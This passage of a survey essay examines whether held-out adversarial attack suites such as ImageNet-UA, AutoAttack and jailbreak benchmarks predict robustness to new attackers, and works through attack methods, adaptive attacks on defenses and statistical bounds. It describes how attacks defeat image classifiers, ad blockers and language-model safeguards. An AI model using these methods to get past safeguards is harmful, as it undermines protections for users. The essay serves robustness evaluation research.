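# Whether held-out attack suites predict robustness to new adversaries

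## What a held-out attack suite is and what it is asked to predict

A held-out attack suite is a fixed list of attacks on a machine-learning model that the model's defenders leave out of its training and use only to test it. An attack is a procedure that searches for an input that the model gets wrong but a person would still judge correctly. For a language model, it is a procedure that makes the model break its rules. Defenders use the suite to estimate how a model will fare against attackers who have not yet appeared, since nobody can test against those directly. Researchers developed most of the vocabulary for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, so the basic ideas are easiest to explain there.

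### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014; picture described in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2017). The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which is too little for a person to see.

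Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. A tiny change to one of them barely affects the model's output, but an attacker can choose the direction of every change so that they all push the output the same way, and the combined change is large.

Measuring resistance to such attacks requires first defining the perturbation set, which contains every changed version of an input that an attack is allowed to produce. In most image research, the set consists of every picture within some distance ε of the original, as measured by a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Attacks under such limits are called Lp attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues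 (2017) intended the set to capture which pictures look alike to a person. They worked with L-infinity and left richer notions of similarity to future research.

The perturbation set is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker can change, what they know, what they can query and what resources they have. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's design and its weights, the numbers learned in training. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or build attacks on a similar model and hope they transfer. Some authors use "threat model" to mean only the perturbation set, so two attackers with the same stated threat model can differ in what they know.

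The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the perturbation set and computes the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that raises the model's loss (a measure of its error) fastest. It takes a short step in that direction and, if the step leaves the perturbation set, moves the image back to the nearest point inside. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often from several random starting points, and succeeds if it finds an image that the model gets wrong.

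Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense: the defender generates attacked inputs against the model as it learns and trains the model to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a one-step attack on handwritten digits, and the model's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

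Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, S the set of allowed changes and L the loss. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the most damaging allowed change. In the outer part, the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low under that change. If the defender could solve the problem perfectly and drive the loss close to zero, no change in S would fool the model, whatever procedure an attacker used to look for one, but changes outside S still might.

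In practice nobody can solve the inner part exactly, and PGD only approximates it. Measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under attack, is therefore an upper limit that a better search can only lower. Mądry and colleagues tested one model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, using the same perturbation set throughout. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

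### Why defenders began to hold attacks out

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a model that resists PGD would resist every attack that relies on gradients, a class they wrote "encompasses all current approaches". In the same paper, they reported that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε learned to handle the narrow range of images those attacks produce, but had no resistance to PGD. A defender who tested these networks only with the one-step attack would have judged the training successful.

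By 2019 this had become a general complaint about how researchers tested defenses. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) objected that most defenses were trained and tested on the same Lp attacks, while real attackers have no reason to stay within an Lp limit or keep their methods fixed. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), warned that a test against a single type of distortion "can give a false sense of security". An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), had already reported that training against one type of perturbation sometimes lowered accuracy against others. The group therefore proposed ImageNet-UA, a suite of varied attacks reserved for testing, and asked defenders not to train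 on them.

Held-out attack suites follow ordinary machine-learning practice, in which developers set aside some data before training and use it to estimate performance on new data. But a held-out attack may not be unforeseen. Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one "unknown to the defense designer" that leaves the true label of the picture unchanged. Once someone has published a suite, its attacks are no longer unforeseen, even if designers keep them out of training, because any designer can read the suite and make choices with its attacks in mind.

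The standard example of attackers who change comes from advertising. Kang and colleagues wrote that advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The study they cite, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), describes a somewhat different contest. Ad blockers usually work from lists of web addresses and fragments of page code, and publishers respond by changing the code. When uBlock began to look for the caption "Sponsored" on Facebook, Facebook kept rewriting the code that displays it. Users saw the same word, but uBlock routinely missed it. Some developers then turned to programs that recognize ads, or the logos that mark them, by their appearance.

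Tramèr and colleagues altered the pixels themselves, in attacks on seven such detectors. For each detector, at least one attack succeeded 100% of the time. For two of them, a change of 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale was enough. The researchers doubted that retraining would keep the ad blockers working. A developer could train on the altered ads, but an advertiser could then generate new ones against the retrained detector with far less effort than the training took. The websites' actual behavior is therefore evidence that attackers change their methods in response to a defense. The prediction that they would do so by altering pixels is well supported, but it rests on laboratory results.

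### Three ways in which an attack can be new

An adversary can be new in several ways, and a held-out suite might predict robustness to one kind of new adversary well and to another hardly at all. The attacker may search more effectively within a perturbation set that the defender already considered, use a perturbation set that the defender did not consider, or study the specific defense and build an attack against it.

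Some new attacks search a known perturbation set better than earlier ones did. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every defense. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from published defense papers, within the pixel limits that the defenses were meant to withstand. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

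The size of the drop varied widely. Accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, so its original test had been nearly right. A model by Zhang and Xu fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. On the second model, an improved PGD attack in AutoAttack that raises the usual loss left accuracy at 71.4%. The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, reduced it to 37.54%. The perturbation set therefore contained damaging images that the search with the usual loss had missed.

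*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested models on a new perturbation set, which rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. A person still recognizes the object easily, but the change can be very large under an Lp norm because the picture's edges now fall on different pixels. The attack needs no gradients. It tries 775 combinations of angle and shift and keeps any that the model misclassifies. For models trained against L-infinity attacks, accuracy fell from 98.65% to 1.20% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 80.21% to 6.02% on CIFAR-10. An MNIST model with no adversarial training did better than the defended one, keeping 26.02% accuracy.

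*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that such a conflict is unavoidable for one simple classification task. The task uses artificial pictures that contain one highly informative pixel among many weak ones. A model that relies on the strong pixel can withstand L-infinity noise, but an attacker can shift the picture to hide that pixel among the others. A model that ignores the places where the strong pixel might land withstands the shift, but it has to rely on weak pixels that small noise can overturn. The proof covers only this task, but it shows that resisting one perturbation set doesn't guarantee resisting a new one, however well the defender has trained the model.

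An adaptive attack is built against a particular defense. Later work on defenses builds on the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Under that definition, the attacker constructs the attack after the defender has completely specified the defense, "takes advantage of knowledge of the defense", and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then modifies the defense, the attack must account for the change to remain adaptive. The attacker's knowledge may come from reading the defense's code or from feedback on trial inputs. A static attack is fixed in advance or run without any change for the defense being tested.

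One of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, by Xie and colleagues, resizes each picture by a random amount and pads it with a random border before classification, so an attacker cannot know exactly what the classifier will receive. Xie and colleagues had tested it against an attack that used a small number of fixed resizing patterns, and accuracy was 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on the full range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over randomly drawn patterns at each step and used the result to update their attack. This reduced accuracy to 0.0% within an L-infinity limit of 0.031, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

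A single attack can be new in several of these ways. The attack on random resizing was adaptive, and it also searched a familiar L-infinity set more effectively. Tramèr and colleagues combined a new perturbation set with adaptation in one of their attacks on ad blockers. The detector they attacked compares a coarse summary of each image with a stored logo, and small pixel noise barely affects the summary. After studying how the detector worked, they added up to three transparent rows and columns to the edge of the logo. Users saw no difference on the page, but the detector no longer found the logo.

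AutoAttack counts as static because nobody alters its procedure to suit the defense, even though it computes gradients from the model being tested and so produces different images for different models. The same is true of most attacks in held-out suites for image classifiers, which specify procedures rather than fixed sets of images. A suite can therefore test each model on new adversarial examples and still contain no adaptive attack.

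### What the score is asked to predict

Athalye and colleagues require a strong defense to resist both existing attacks and future attacks within its threat model. They point out that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. A held-out suite is meant to provide evidence about future attacks without proving that all of them fail. The number it produces can be read in two ways.

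Both readings appear in Kang and colleagues' description of ImageNet-UA. They say that the suite gives no exhaustive guarantee over all conceivable attacks, which is the cautious reading. A good score then means only that the model resisted these attacks, at these strengths, on these pictures. They also call the suite a diverse "unforeseen test distribution", which implies that its attacks are a sample, and compare it with tests in which the data differ from the training data. If the suite's attacks and future attacks are exchangeable, meaning that one can treat them all as draws from one population whose order carries no information, then the score on the suite estimates the score against the next attack, and a larger suite gives a better estimate. If attackers choose their next method because the defense has dealt with the earlier ones, as Facebook did with its caption, the score no longer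 supports that estimate, and a larger suite only covers more of the attacks already known.

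## Finding out which attacks a suite contains and how they were chosen

A reader can treat a suite's score as an estimate only after finding out which attacks the suite contains, who picked them and which attacks they could choose from. ImageNet-UA is a good example because its designers explained most of their choices and later changed many of them. In OpenAI's August 2019 announcement, Kang and colleagues suggested four attacks as a starting point. They used six in the 2019 version of the paper and eight in the 2023 version, whose first author is Maximilian Kaufmann.

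| | 2019 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Test attacks | L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow, Gabor | Elastic, JPEG, Snow, Gabor, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel |
| Sizes per attack | Six | Three, with the middle one as the default |
| Pictures | 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs | The full ImageNet |
| Score | mUAR, relative to models trained on each attack | UA2, plain accuracy under attack |

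Four names appear in both lists, but they don't always refer to the same procedure. For example, Gabor covers a picture with a wavy texture. The 2019 version searched over properties of the waves, such as their orientation, while the 2023 version searched over the scattered points used to build the texture. A score "on ImageNet-UA" is therefore hard to interpret unless the version is given.

### The 2019 score

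Attack sizes have no common unit. In the 2019 version, the strongest Fog setting has size 8,192 and the strongest JPEG setting has size 2. Kang and colleagues made the attacks comparable by asking how well a defender could do who knew each attack in advance. They trained models against an attack A and recorded the best accuracy that any of them kept at size ε. They called this the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε). The score of a model against one attack is its Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

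UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Here Acc(A, ε) is the tested model's accuracy under attack A at size ε. The overall score, mUAR, is the unweighted average of UAR over the six attacks. A UAR near 100 means the tested model, without having seen the attack in training, does about as well against it as a model adversarially trained on it.

The same accuracy can produce quite different scores because the denominator varies by attack. Models trained on JPEG average 59% accuracy over its six sizes, and models trained on Fog average 75% over theirs, so a model that averaged 30% against both would score 51 on JPEG and 40 on Fog. The designers published the denominators, so a defender needs only six test runs per attack and doesn't have to train on the held-out attacks. But all the ImageNet denominators come from ResNet-50 networks, so a defender who uses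 a larger network may score higher partly because of its size.

The designers also had to choose the sizes of the distortions. When they tested only small ones, an L2-trained model seemed to resist Elastic, which warps the picture, but larger ones showed that it didn't. They therefore gave each attack a range, from the largest size that barely hurt a model trained on the attack to the size at which accuracy fell below 25% or people became confused. Within that range they kept the six sizes whose ATA values came closest to those of the L-infinity attack. For Gabor, they chose six of ten sizes between 6.25 and 3,200. This procedure prevents an attack from looking easy only because its distortions were too small. It also matches the difficulty of every attack to that of L-infinity, the norm that the designers wanted the suite to go beyond.

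This calibration does not make the six attacks representative of others, and the designers did not claim that it did. They disclaimed any exhaustive guarantee and said that doing well on their new attacks would demonstrate robustness to occlusion, spatial similarity and simulated weather.

### From all future attackers to a list of eight

In the 2023 version, Kang and colleagues defined what they wanted to measure before they defined the score. They described the unforeseen robustness of a classifier f as its accuracy under a distribution of adversaries:

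average, over examples (x, y) from D and adversaries A from 𝒜, of [ min over x′ in S(A, x) of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

D is the distribution of pictures and labels, and 𝒜 is the distribution of adversaries. S(A, x) is adversary A's perturbation set for picture x. The expression 1{f(x′) = y} equals 1 if the classifier f labels x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets every allowed version of it right.

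Nobody can compute this quantity, since nobody knows 𝒜. The designers replaced it with a finite set of attacks, each with a fixed size ε_A and the same weight:

UA2 = (1/8) × [sum of Acc(A, ε_A, f) over the eight core attacks]

The definition covers whatever adversaries a deployed model will meet. UA2 replaces them with eight attacks, each with a probability of one in eight, and gives every other attack a probability of zero. Any inference from UA2 to attacks outside the list depends on this replacement. If the designers had drawn the eight at random from 𝒜, their average would be a fair estimate of the defined quantity, and its error could be bounded statistically. But there is no list of future attacks to draw from. The designers invented eighteen of their nineteen attacks, adapted the other from earlier work, and picked the eight "for diversity and effectiveness across model scale".

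This selection could shift the score in either direction. Choosing effective attacks should make UA2 lower than accuracy against a typical new attack, but leaving out kinds of attack that are hard to build into a benchmark could make it higher.

Weighting the attacks equally is a further assumption. One ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity attacks keeps 23.9% accuracy under Wood and 0.7% under Kaleidoscope, and its UA2 is 10.0. This UA2 would be its accuracy against attackers who picked one of the eight methods at random. An attacker who could try several methods would soon settle on Kaleidoscope. The adversary in the definition is also drawn without regard to f, so the definition describes attackers who don't choose their method to suit the model.

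Like any measured robust accuracy, UA2 is also only an upper limit, because it relies on a search that may miss the exact minimum. The benchmark's designers found a large gap of this kind when they tested DINOv2, its best-scoring model, with ordinary L-infinity attacks. PGD left the large version of the model with 15.3% accuracy at a limit of 4/255, but two of the attacks in AutoAttack reduced it to 0.0%. The core attacks also use PGD, so a better search might lower those results too.

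### One search method behind nineteen attacks

All nineteen attacks have the same structure. A function A takes the original picture x and a set of hidden variables δ, and produces the attacked picture x′ = A(x, δ). The attacker may choose any δ whose L-infinity or L2 norm is at most ε, and uses PGD to look for one that makes the classifier fail. (The 2023 version prints this as a search for the lowest loss on the true label. That must be a slip, since it would help the classifier.)

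In the JPEG attack, the hidden variables are changes to the numbers that a JPEG file stores. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The attack changes the strength of each pattern by up to 3/255 at the medium setting, rounds the results as JPEG does, and converts them back into pixels. To choose the changes, it runs PGD for 80 steps on the wave strengths instead of on the pixels. Each step uses the gradient of the classifier's loss, traced back through the conversion to the wave strengths. Rounding normally blocks gradients, so the attack uses an existing technique to get around it. The 3/255 limit applies to the wave strengths, so a single pixel can change by much more.

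The other attacks work the same way except in how they use the hidden variables to change the picture. Wood uses a sine function to draw concentric rings over the picture, and its hidden variables shift the inputs to that function. In Elastic, the hidden variables set how far and in which direction each pixel moves, and in Snow they set the brightness of individual flakes.

The suite therefore varies the kind of change an attacker makes to a picture far more than the method of searching for it. A defense that accidentally made gradients useless to attackers could score higher on all nineteen attacks without being any more robust. To guard against this, the designers required defenders to let attackers compute gradients. Attacks were much weaker without gradients in the designers' own comparison, where 1,000 random trials per picture left average accuracy at 74.1% and gradient search lowered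 it to 7.2%.

Kaleidoscope, which lays colored polygons over the image, is an exception. With random settings and no search, it cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3%, whereas random Snow left it at 74.8%. For that network, the Kaleidoscope result mostly measures robustness to polygons, whether they are placed at random or by an attacker.

### The rules for admitting an attack

Kang and colleagues wanted attacks that anyone could run. Each had to be differentiable, so that PGD could search it quickly, and most of the nineteen take little longer than an ordinary PGD attack. Each needed an exact limit on its hidden variables, which defines the perturbation set and lets a tester adjust the attack's strength. Each also had to work on any image dataset without a separate generative model and preserve the image's meaning.

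These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but only the last has much to do with attackers. Someone who wants to get a prohibited image past one company's filter doesn't need a method that works on other datasets or has a precise limit. The rules select attacks that are convenient to test with, and nobody has shown that these are typical of the attacks models will face.

The designers checked the rule about meaning by showing people pictures from a subset of ImageNet, attacked at medium strength, along with clean ones. People chose from a list of possible labels or marked a picture as too corrupted to judge. Four people rated each picture, and the designers used the majority answer. People chose the right label for 95.4% of clean pictures and, by the designers' figure, 91.2% of attacked ones, though the eight rates in their table average 90.8%. For seven of the attacks, people labeled at least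 90% of the pictures correctly. For Glitch, which greys out the picture and shifts its colors in horizontal bars, they labeled 80.2% correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. Some of the Glitch pictures that a model gets wrong are therefore ones that people also get wrong, and those pictures aren't a clean test of robustness. For the other seven attacks, the gap between people and models is far too wide for damaged pictures to explain.

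Defenders may use the eleven attacks outside the core set to tune their methods, and testers may use them for a fuller evaluation. Fog was a test attack in 2019 but belongs to this group in 2023. Tuning on the eleven makes the eight test attacks less of a surprise, because the same team built all nineteen on the same plan.

### What the rules leave out

The suite contains no attacks on physical objects. In the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues left out altered stop signs and eyeglass frames because these attacks require someone to make the object and suit only certain kinds of picture. Yet when they announced the work on OpenAI's site, they gave fake eyeglasses and adversarial stickers as examples of unforeseen attacks that a narrow test would miss. The closest substitute is Prison, one of the eleven extra attacks, which lays grey bars over a picture and changes only the pixels inside the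 bars.

The designers also excluded edits made with generative models, which they considered unstable and hard to bound. Attackers have since gained better generative tools. *TaFD* (2026), in its overview of attacks, describes a shift from older image generators to diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. An attacker can steer those steps toward a wrong class or search the realistic pictures the model can produce. According to the overview, such attacks may get past standard adversarial training.

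The suite excludes the rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues had used to break L-infinity-trained models, because the brute-force search they relied on was too slow. None of the nineteen attacks rotates the whole image. The suite also has no attacks that rely only on queries. That omission is less serious when gradients are reliable, because an attacker who can read the model's weights can usually search the same perturbation set at least as well as one who sees only its outputs.

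Attacks aimed at one particular defense could not qualify for the suite, because every attack in it has to run unchanged on any model. This requirement excludes, for example, the method that Athalye and colleagues used against random resizing. It also excludes Facebook's changes to its page code, even though the designers used ad blocking as an example.

### The case for a broader list

These gaps don't justify the older practice of testing a defense only on the norm used in its training, which covers just one type of attack. According to Kang and colleagues, testing on both L-infinity and L2 helps little, because the two tests give very similar information. In their 2019 experiments, stronger L-infinity training kept improving results on L-infinity attacks after the average over the six held-out attacks had begun to fall. A tester who used only L-infinity attacks would have chosen a model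 that did worse on average against the held-out ones.

A suite can expose a weakness without being representative of future attacks. A model that fails under Snow is vulnerable to at least one attack that its designer didn't train against. Inferring robustness to future attacks from a good score, however, requires assuming that the suite resembles those attacks. A shared list also stops each defender from choosing favorable tests. The 2023 designers noted that several groups already had defenses meant to generalize to new attacks, but that nobody could compare them properly without a common benchmark.

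### How suites from 2025 and 2026 choose their attacks

Researchers can train on the attacks in a published list. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned models on 21 attacks and reported accuracy against the same 21. Seventeen came from the ImageNet-UA collection, including all eight of its core attacks. This was legitimate because they aimed for robustness to many known attacks, but the core attacks are no longer held out for models trained this way.

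Wang and colleagues also dropped the equal weights. For two of their datasets, they gave each of three Lp attacks a weight of 6 and each of the other eighteen attacks a weight of 1, so the three Lp attacks carried half of the total weight in the average. For street-view pictures of house numbers, they gave the extra weight to snow, blur and fog instead, with self-driving cars in mind. Changing the weights can make the same list of attacks represent quite different populations of attackers, depending on what the tester expects.

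Attacks can also be selected by measurement. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, started with a pool of seven attack algorithms that look for the smallest change that fools a model, under the L-infinity norm, the L2 norm and two others. For each picture, the smallest change found by any algorithm is the pool's worst case. Their program then builds a suite that needs less computation than the full pool. At each step, it either adds an attack or gives more computation to one already chosen, whichever most reduces the remaining gap to the worst case per unit of computation.

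Scionis and colleagues made these choices on 17 defenses and checked the result on 13 others, splitting the defenses at random. Under every norm and at every budget, the suite came almost as close to the pool's worst case on the new defenses as on the old ones, with a difference of less than 0.4 percentage points. At the largest budget, it also matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 new defenses under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. Because the split was random, this is good evidence that the suite works on similar defenses. They did not split the attacks in the same way. The worst case comes from the seven algorithms in the pool, so the result gives no information about how much an eighth algorithm would find, or about changes that no norm describes.

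For language models, the main concern has been coverage. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, built version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark from attacks it described as public and widely known. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set out a different method for the consortium in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They objected that many benchmark designers give no principled reason for including some attacks and omitting others. Famous jailbreaks then crowd out less visible ones, and model developers may end up defending against familiar patterns.

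Maple and colleagues address this by classifying attacks by how they manipulate the model, for instance by encoding a request or by rewording it without changing its meaning. Each prompt belongs to exactly one category, and testers sample across the categories so that no family dominates. The published benchmark results use a first tier of attacks, and two further tiers are for research. Maple and colleagues also list what they exclude, such as attacks spread over several turns of conversation and instructions hidden in outside material that the model reads. Readers of ImageNet-UA have to infer what it excludes from its designers' remarks about other people's attacks.

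Sampling by category ensures a spread of attack mechanisms, but only of those that somebody has already described. MLCommons (2026) plans to revise the categories as new strategies appear. The February 2026 release contains the method but no benchmark results.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues designed the benchmark in *Jailbreak Distillation* so that its prompts can be replaced. They run existing jailbreak algorithms against a small set of development models, collect the resulting prompts and keep a subset that works well. Testers can repeat the process when the old prompts become less effective. Because the selection favors prompts that succeed, the attack success rate measures performance under deliberately hard conditions rather than against an average attacker. Rerunning the same algorithms produces new prompts, but a new method of attack can enter the benchmark only after someone has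 invented it and the benchmark's maintainers have added it.

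## Working out what a finite list of attacks can prove

How much a good score proves is easiest to calculate if the suite's attacks and all future attacks are independent draws from one population. This is also the assumption that most favors held-out suites. The tester decides what counts as breaking the model, for example pushing its accuracy below 50%. Each attack in the population then either breaks the model or doesn't, and the unknown is p, the share that break it.

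### Results when attacks are random draws

If a tester draws n attacks, the chance that none of them breaks the model is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA the limit is 31%, so a model that withstood all eight could still be vulnerable to almost a third of the attacks in the population. For all nineteen attacks in the benchmark the limit is 15%. These are upper limits, so the true share could be zero. But few models withstand every attack, and if one of the eight core attacks breaks the model, the limit rises from 31% to 47%.

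Average accuracy needs a different calculation, because each attack now contributes a number between 0 and 1 and not a yes or a no. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average of n independent numbers in that range lies t or more from the population average:

P(|suite average − population average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

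| Attacks in the suite | Upper limit on the share that break the model, if none in the suite did | Margin on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 48 points |
| 19 | 15% | 31 points |
| 59 | 5% | 18 points |
| 299 | 1% | 8 points |

The ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 10.0 on the eight core attacks could therefore have a population average anywhere from 0% to 58%.

A test can include too few attempts to prove a required success rate, even if every attempt succeeds. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) describes a stability test with 100 altered versions of each example, which required the lower confidence limit on the success rate to reach 0.99. At the test's strict confidence level, 100 successes out of 100 gave a lower limit of only 0.948. Even a perfectly stable example would have needed at least 528 versions to pass.

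Hoeffding's margins are wide because they hold for any pattern of scores. A tester could calculate a narrower margin from the spread of the observed scores, but with few attacks that margin can be too narrow. For example, if 95% of the attacks in a population leave a model with 80% accuracy and 5% leave it with none, eight randomly chosen attacks would all come from the first group 66% of the time. Every score would then be 80%, and the calculated margin would be zero. The suite average would be only four points too high, but the tester would have no sign that some attacks reduce accuracy to zero.

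These figures hold only if the developer chose the model before seeing the suite's results. A developer who tests 20 models and keeps one with a clean record has had 20 chances to get that record by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 models, which raises the limit for eight attacks from 31% to 53%.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use this correction in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, where the guardrails are language models that decide whether to block a request. In one procedure, they write a pool of candidate instructions for the guardrail, test each on malicious requests kept out of the training data, and keep only those whose upper limit on missed attacks is below a target. When the guardrail misses nothing, their formula reduces to the one for a clean record. The guarantee applies to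 future requests from the same distribution as the test requests, so it would not cover an attacker who learned what the guardrail blocks and wrote something different.

### Why more test pictures do not help

Benchmarks often test each attack on thousands of pictures, which seems to promise much more precision. But the question is about attacks outside the suite, so the unit being sampled is the attack. More pictures show more exactly how a model does against Snow without revealing anything about an attack that nobody ran. If n is the number of attacks and m the number of pictures per attack, then

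variance of the suite average = B/n + W/(nm)

where B is the variance between attacks and W the variance between pictures under the same attack. Adding pictures shrinks only the term with W.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the same problem in language-model tests whose questions come in related groups. If the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation. In an attack suite, the results from each attack form a group. Grouping inflates the variance by a factor that depends on ρ, the correlation between two results from the same group. According to *GYROval* (2026), survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of results in each group.

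With eight attacks, 100 pictures each and a ρ of 0.1, the 800 results are equivalent to about 73 independent ones. Using 10,000 pictures per attack gives 80,000 results, but these are equivalent to only about 80 independent ones. If ρ is 1, the results are equivalent to eight independent ones however many pictures the tester uses, and a bound from Hoeffding's inequality must hold even then. Testers could estimate the correlation from the data, but the standard formulas understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum.

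Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, proved a related result for models that must work in new settings, such as a diagnostic system used on new patients. They assumed that the settings were drawn at random and that each provided, in effect, unlimited data. Even then, the number of settings needed grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε². The term ε is the permitted error in the estimated share of settings where a model does badly, δ is the permitted chance of exceeding that error, and d measures how flexible the class of models is.

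For linear models that can return several candidate labels, d is infinite when the data have more than one dimension and the settings are unrestricted, so no number of settings gives a guarantee for every model in the class. Tsibulsky and colleagues recovered a guarantee by assuming that the data in every setting follow bell-shaped distributions of related form. By analogy, a developer who tunes a flexible model against a suite may need far more attacks than the table suggests, because the table applies to a single model fixed in advance.

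### When the attacker can choose

An attacker with many tries needs only a small share of attacks to work. If 5% of attacks work, the chance that at least one of 60 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

A clean record gives less assurance than the table suggests. The upper limit is the value of p at which n random attacks would all fail only 5% of the time. If p is at that limit, an attacker who also draws n random attacks has a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that an attacker with 60 tries has at most a 5% chance, the tester would have to bring the upper limit on p below 0.09%, which takes a clean record on about 3,500 attacks.

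Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help the defender because sixty variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason. A company can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker limited to three has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once.

So far the attacker has drawn methods at random and stopped at the first success. If nine attacks are exchangeable and the developer built the model without reference to any of them, the chance that the ninth does more damage than each of the first eight is at most one in nine, because any of the nine was equally likely to come last. An adaptive attacker chooses a method for its effect on this particular model, so the attacks are no longer exchangeable and the bound may not hold.

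If a model resists 95 of 100 possible methods, an attacker who picks one at random succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the model can try all 100 in private and then use only one that works, so the attack the defender sees always succeeds. In both cases, 5% of the methods work. But the second attacker chooses the last attack because it works, so an attack's place in the order is now evidence of whether it succeeds.

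Not every attacker behaves like this. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Yuan and colleagues on explicit images that spammers had disguised to get past filters. Yuan and colleagues found seven main types of disguise, many of them obvious to the eye, and judged that the spammers probably used a fixed set of techniques rather than gradient-based search. A suite sampled from such images could predict a filter's performance on the next batch fairly well, unless the filter's success led the spammers to adopt a new disguise.

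### Changes that no list covers

A result on a list of attacks does not logically imply the same result on changes outside the list. Let U contain all starting pictures and every picture the listed attacks can produce from them. Assume the listed attacks preserve meaning, so every picture in U has one correct label. If the list does not cover every meaning-preserving change, at least one of those changes turns a picture x into a picture z outside U.

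A classifier that correctly labels every picture the listed attacks can produce has 100% robust accuracy against those attacks, however well they search. The same classifier can still mislabel every picture outside that set.

Such a classifier can be simple. It might label every picture correctly except those with a certain logo in the corner, which it labels "toaster". If no listed attack can add the logo, the classifier gets a perfect score on the suite.

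The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training would produce one. Trained models use the same features on many pictures, so resistance to one change may well carry over to another. The argument also applies to ordinary test sets, since some classifier is right on every photograph in a given test set and wrong on all others. Test sets are still informative because developers draw the photographs at random and build the classifier without them. An attack suite is not a random sample, so any conclusion about attacks outside it requires an assumption about attackers or models.

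One assumption that might extend a guarantee beyond the tested attacks is that a model's answer cannot change between inputs that are very close together. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) discusses this assumption for search programs tested on reworded or misspelled text. In that setting, a certificate covers only the variants that a fixed procedure generates, and extending it to a continuous range of changes requires an additional "covering" condition. For images, this would mean that every allowed version has to be close to a tested one.

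Covering an L-infinity set by direct testing is hopeless. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If the set has radius 8/255, putting a tested version within 4/255 of every picture in it takes two values for each number. That makes 2^3072 versions, which is more than 10^924.

### Bounding the loss under an unforeseen attack

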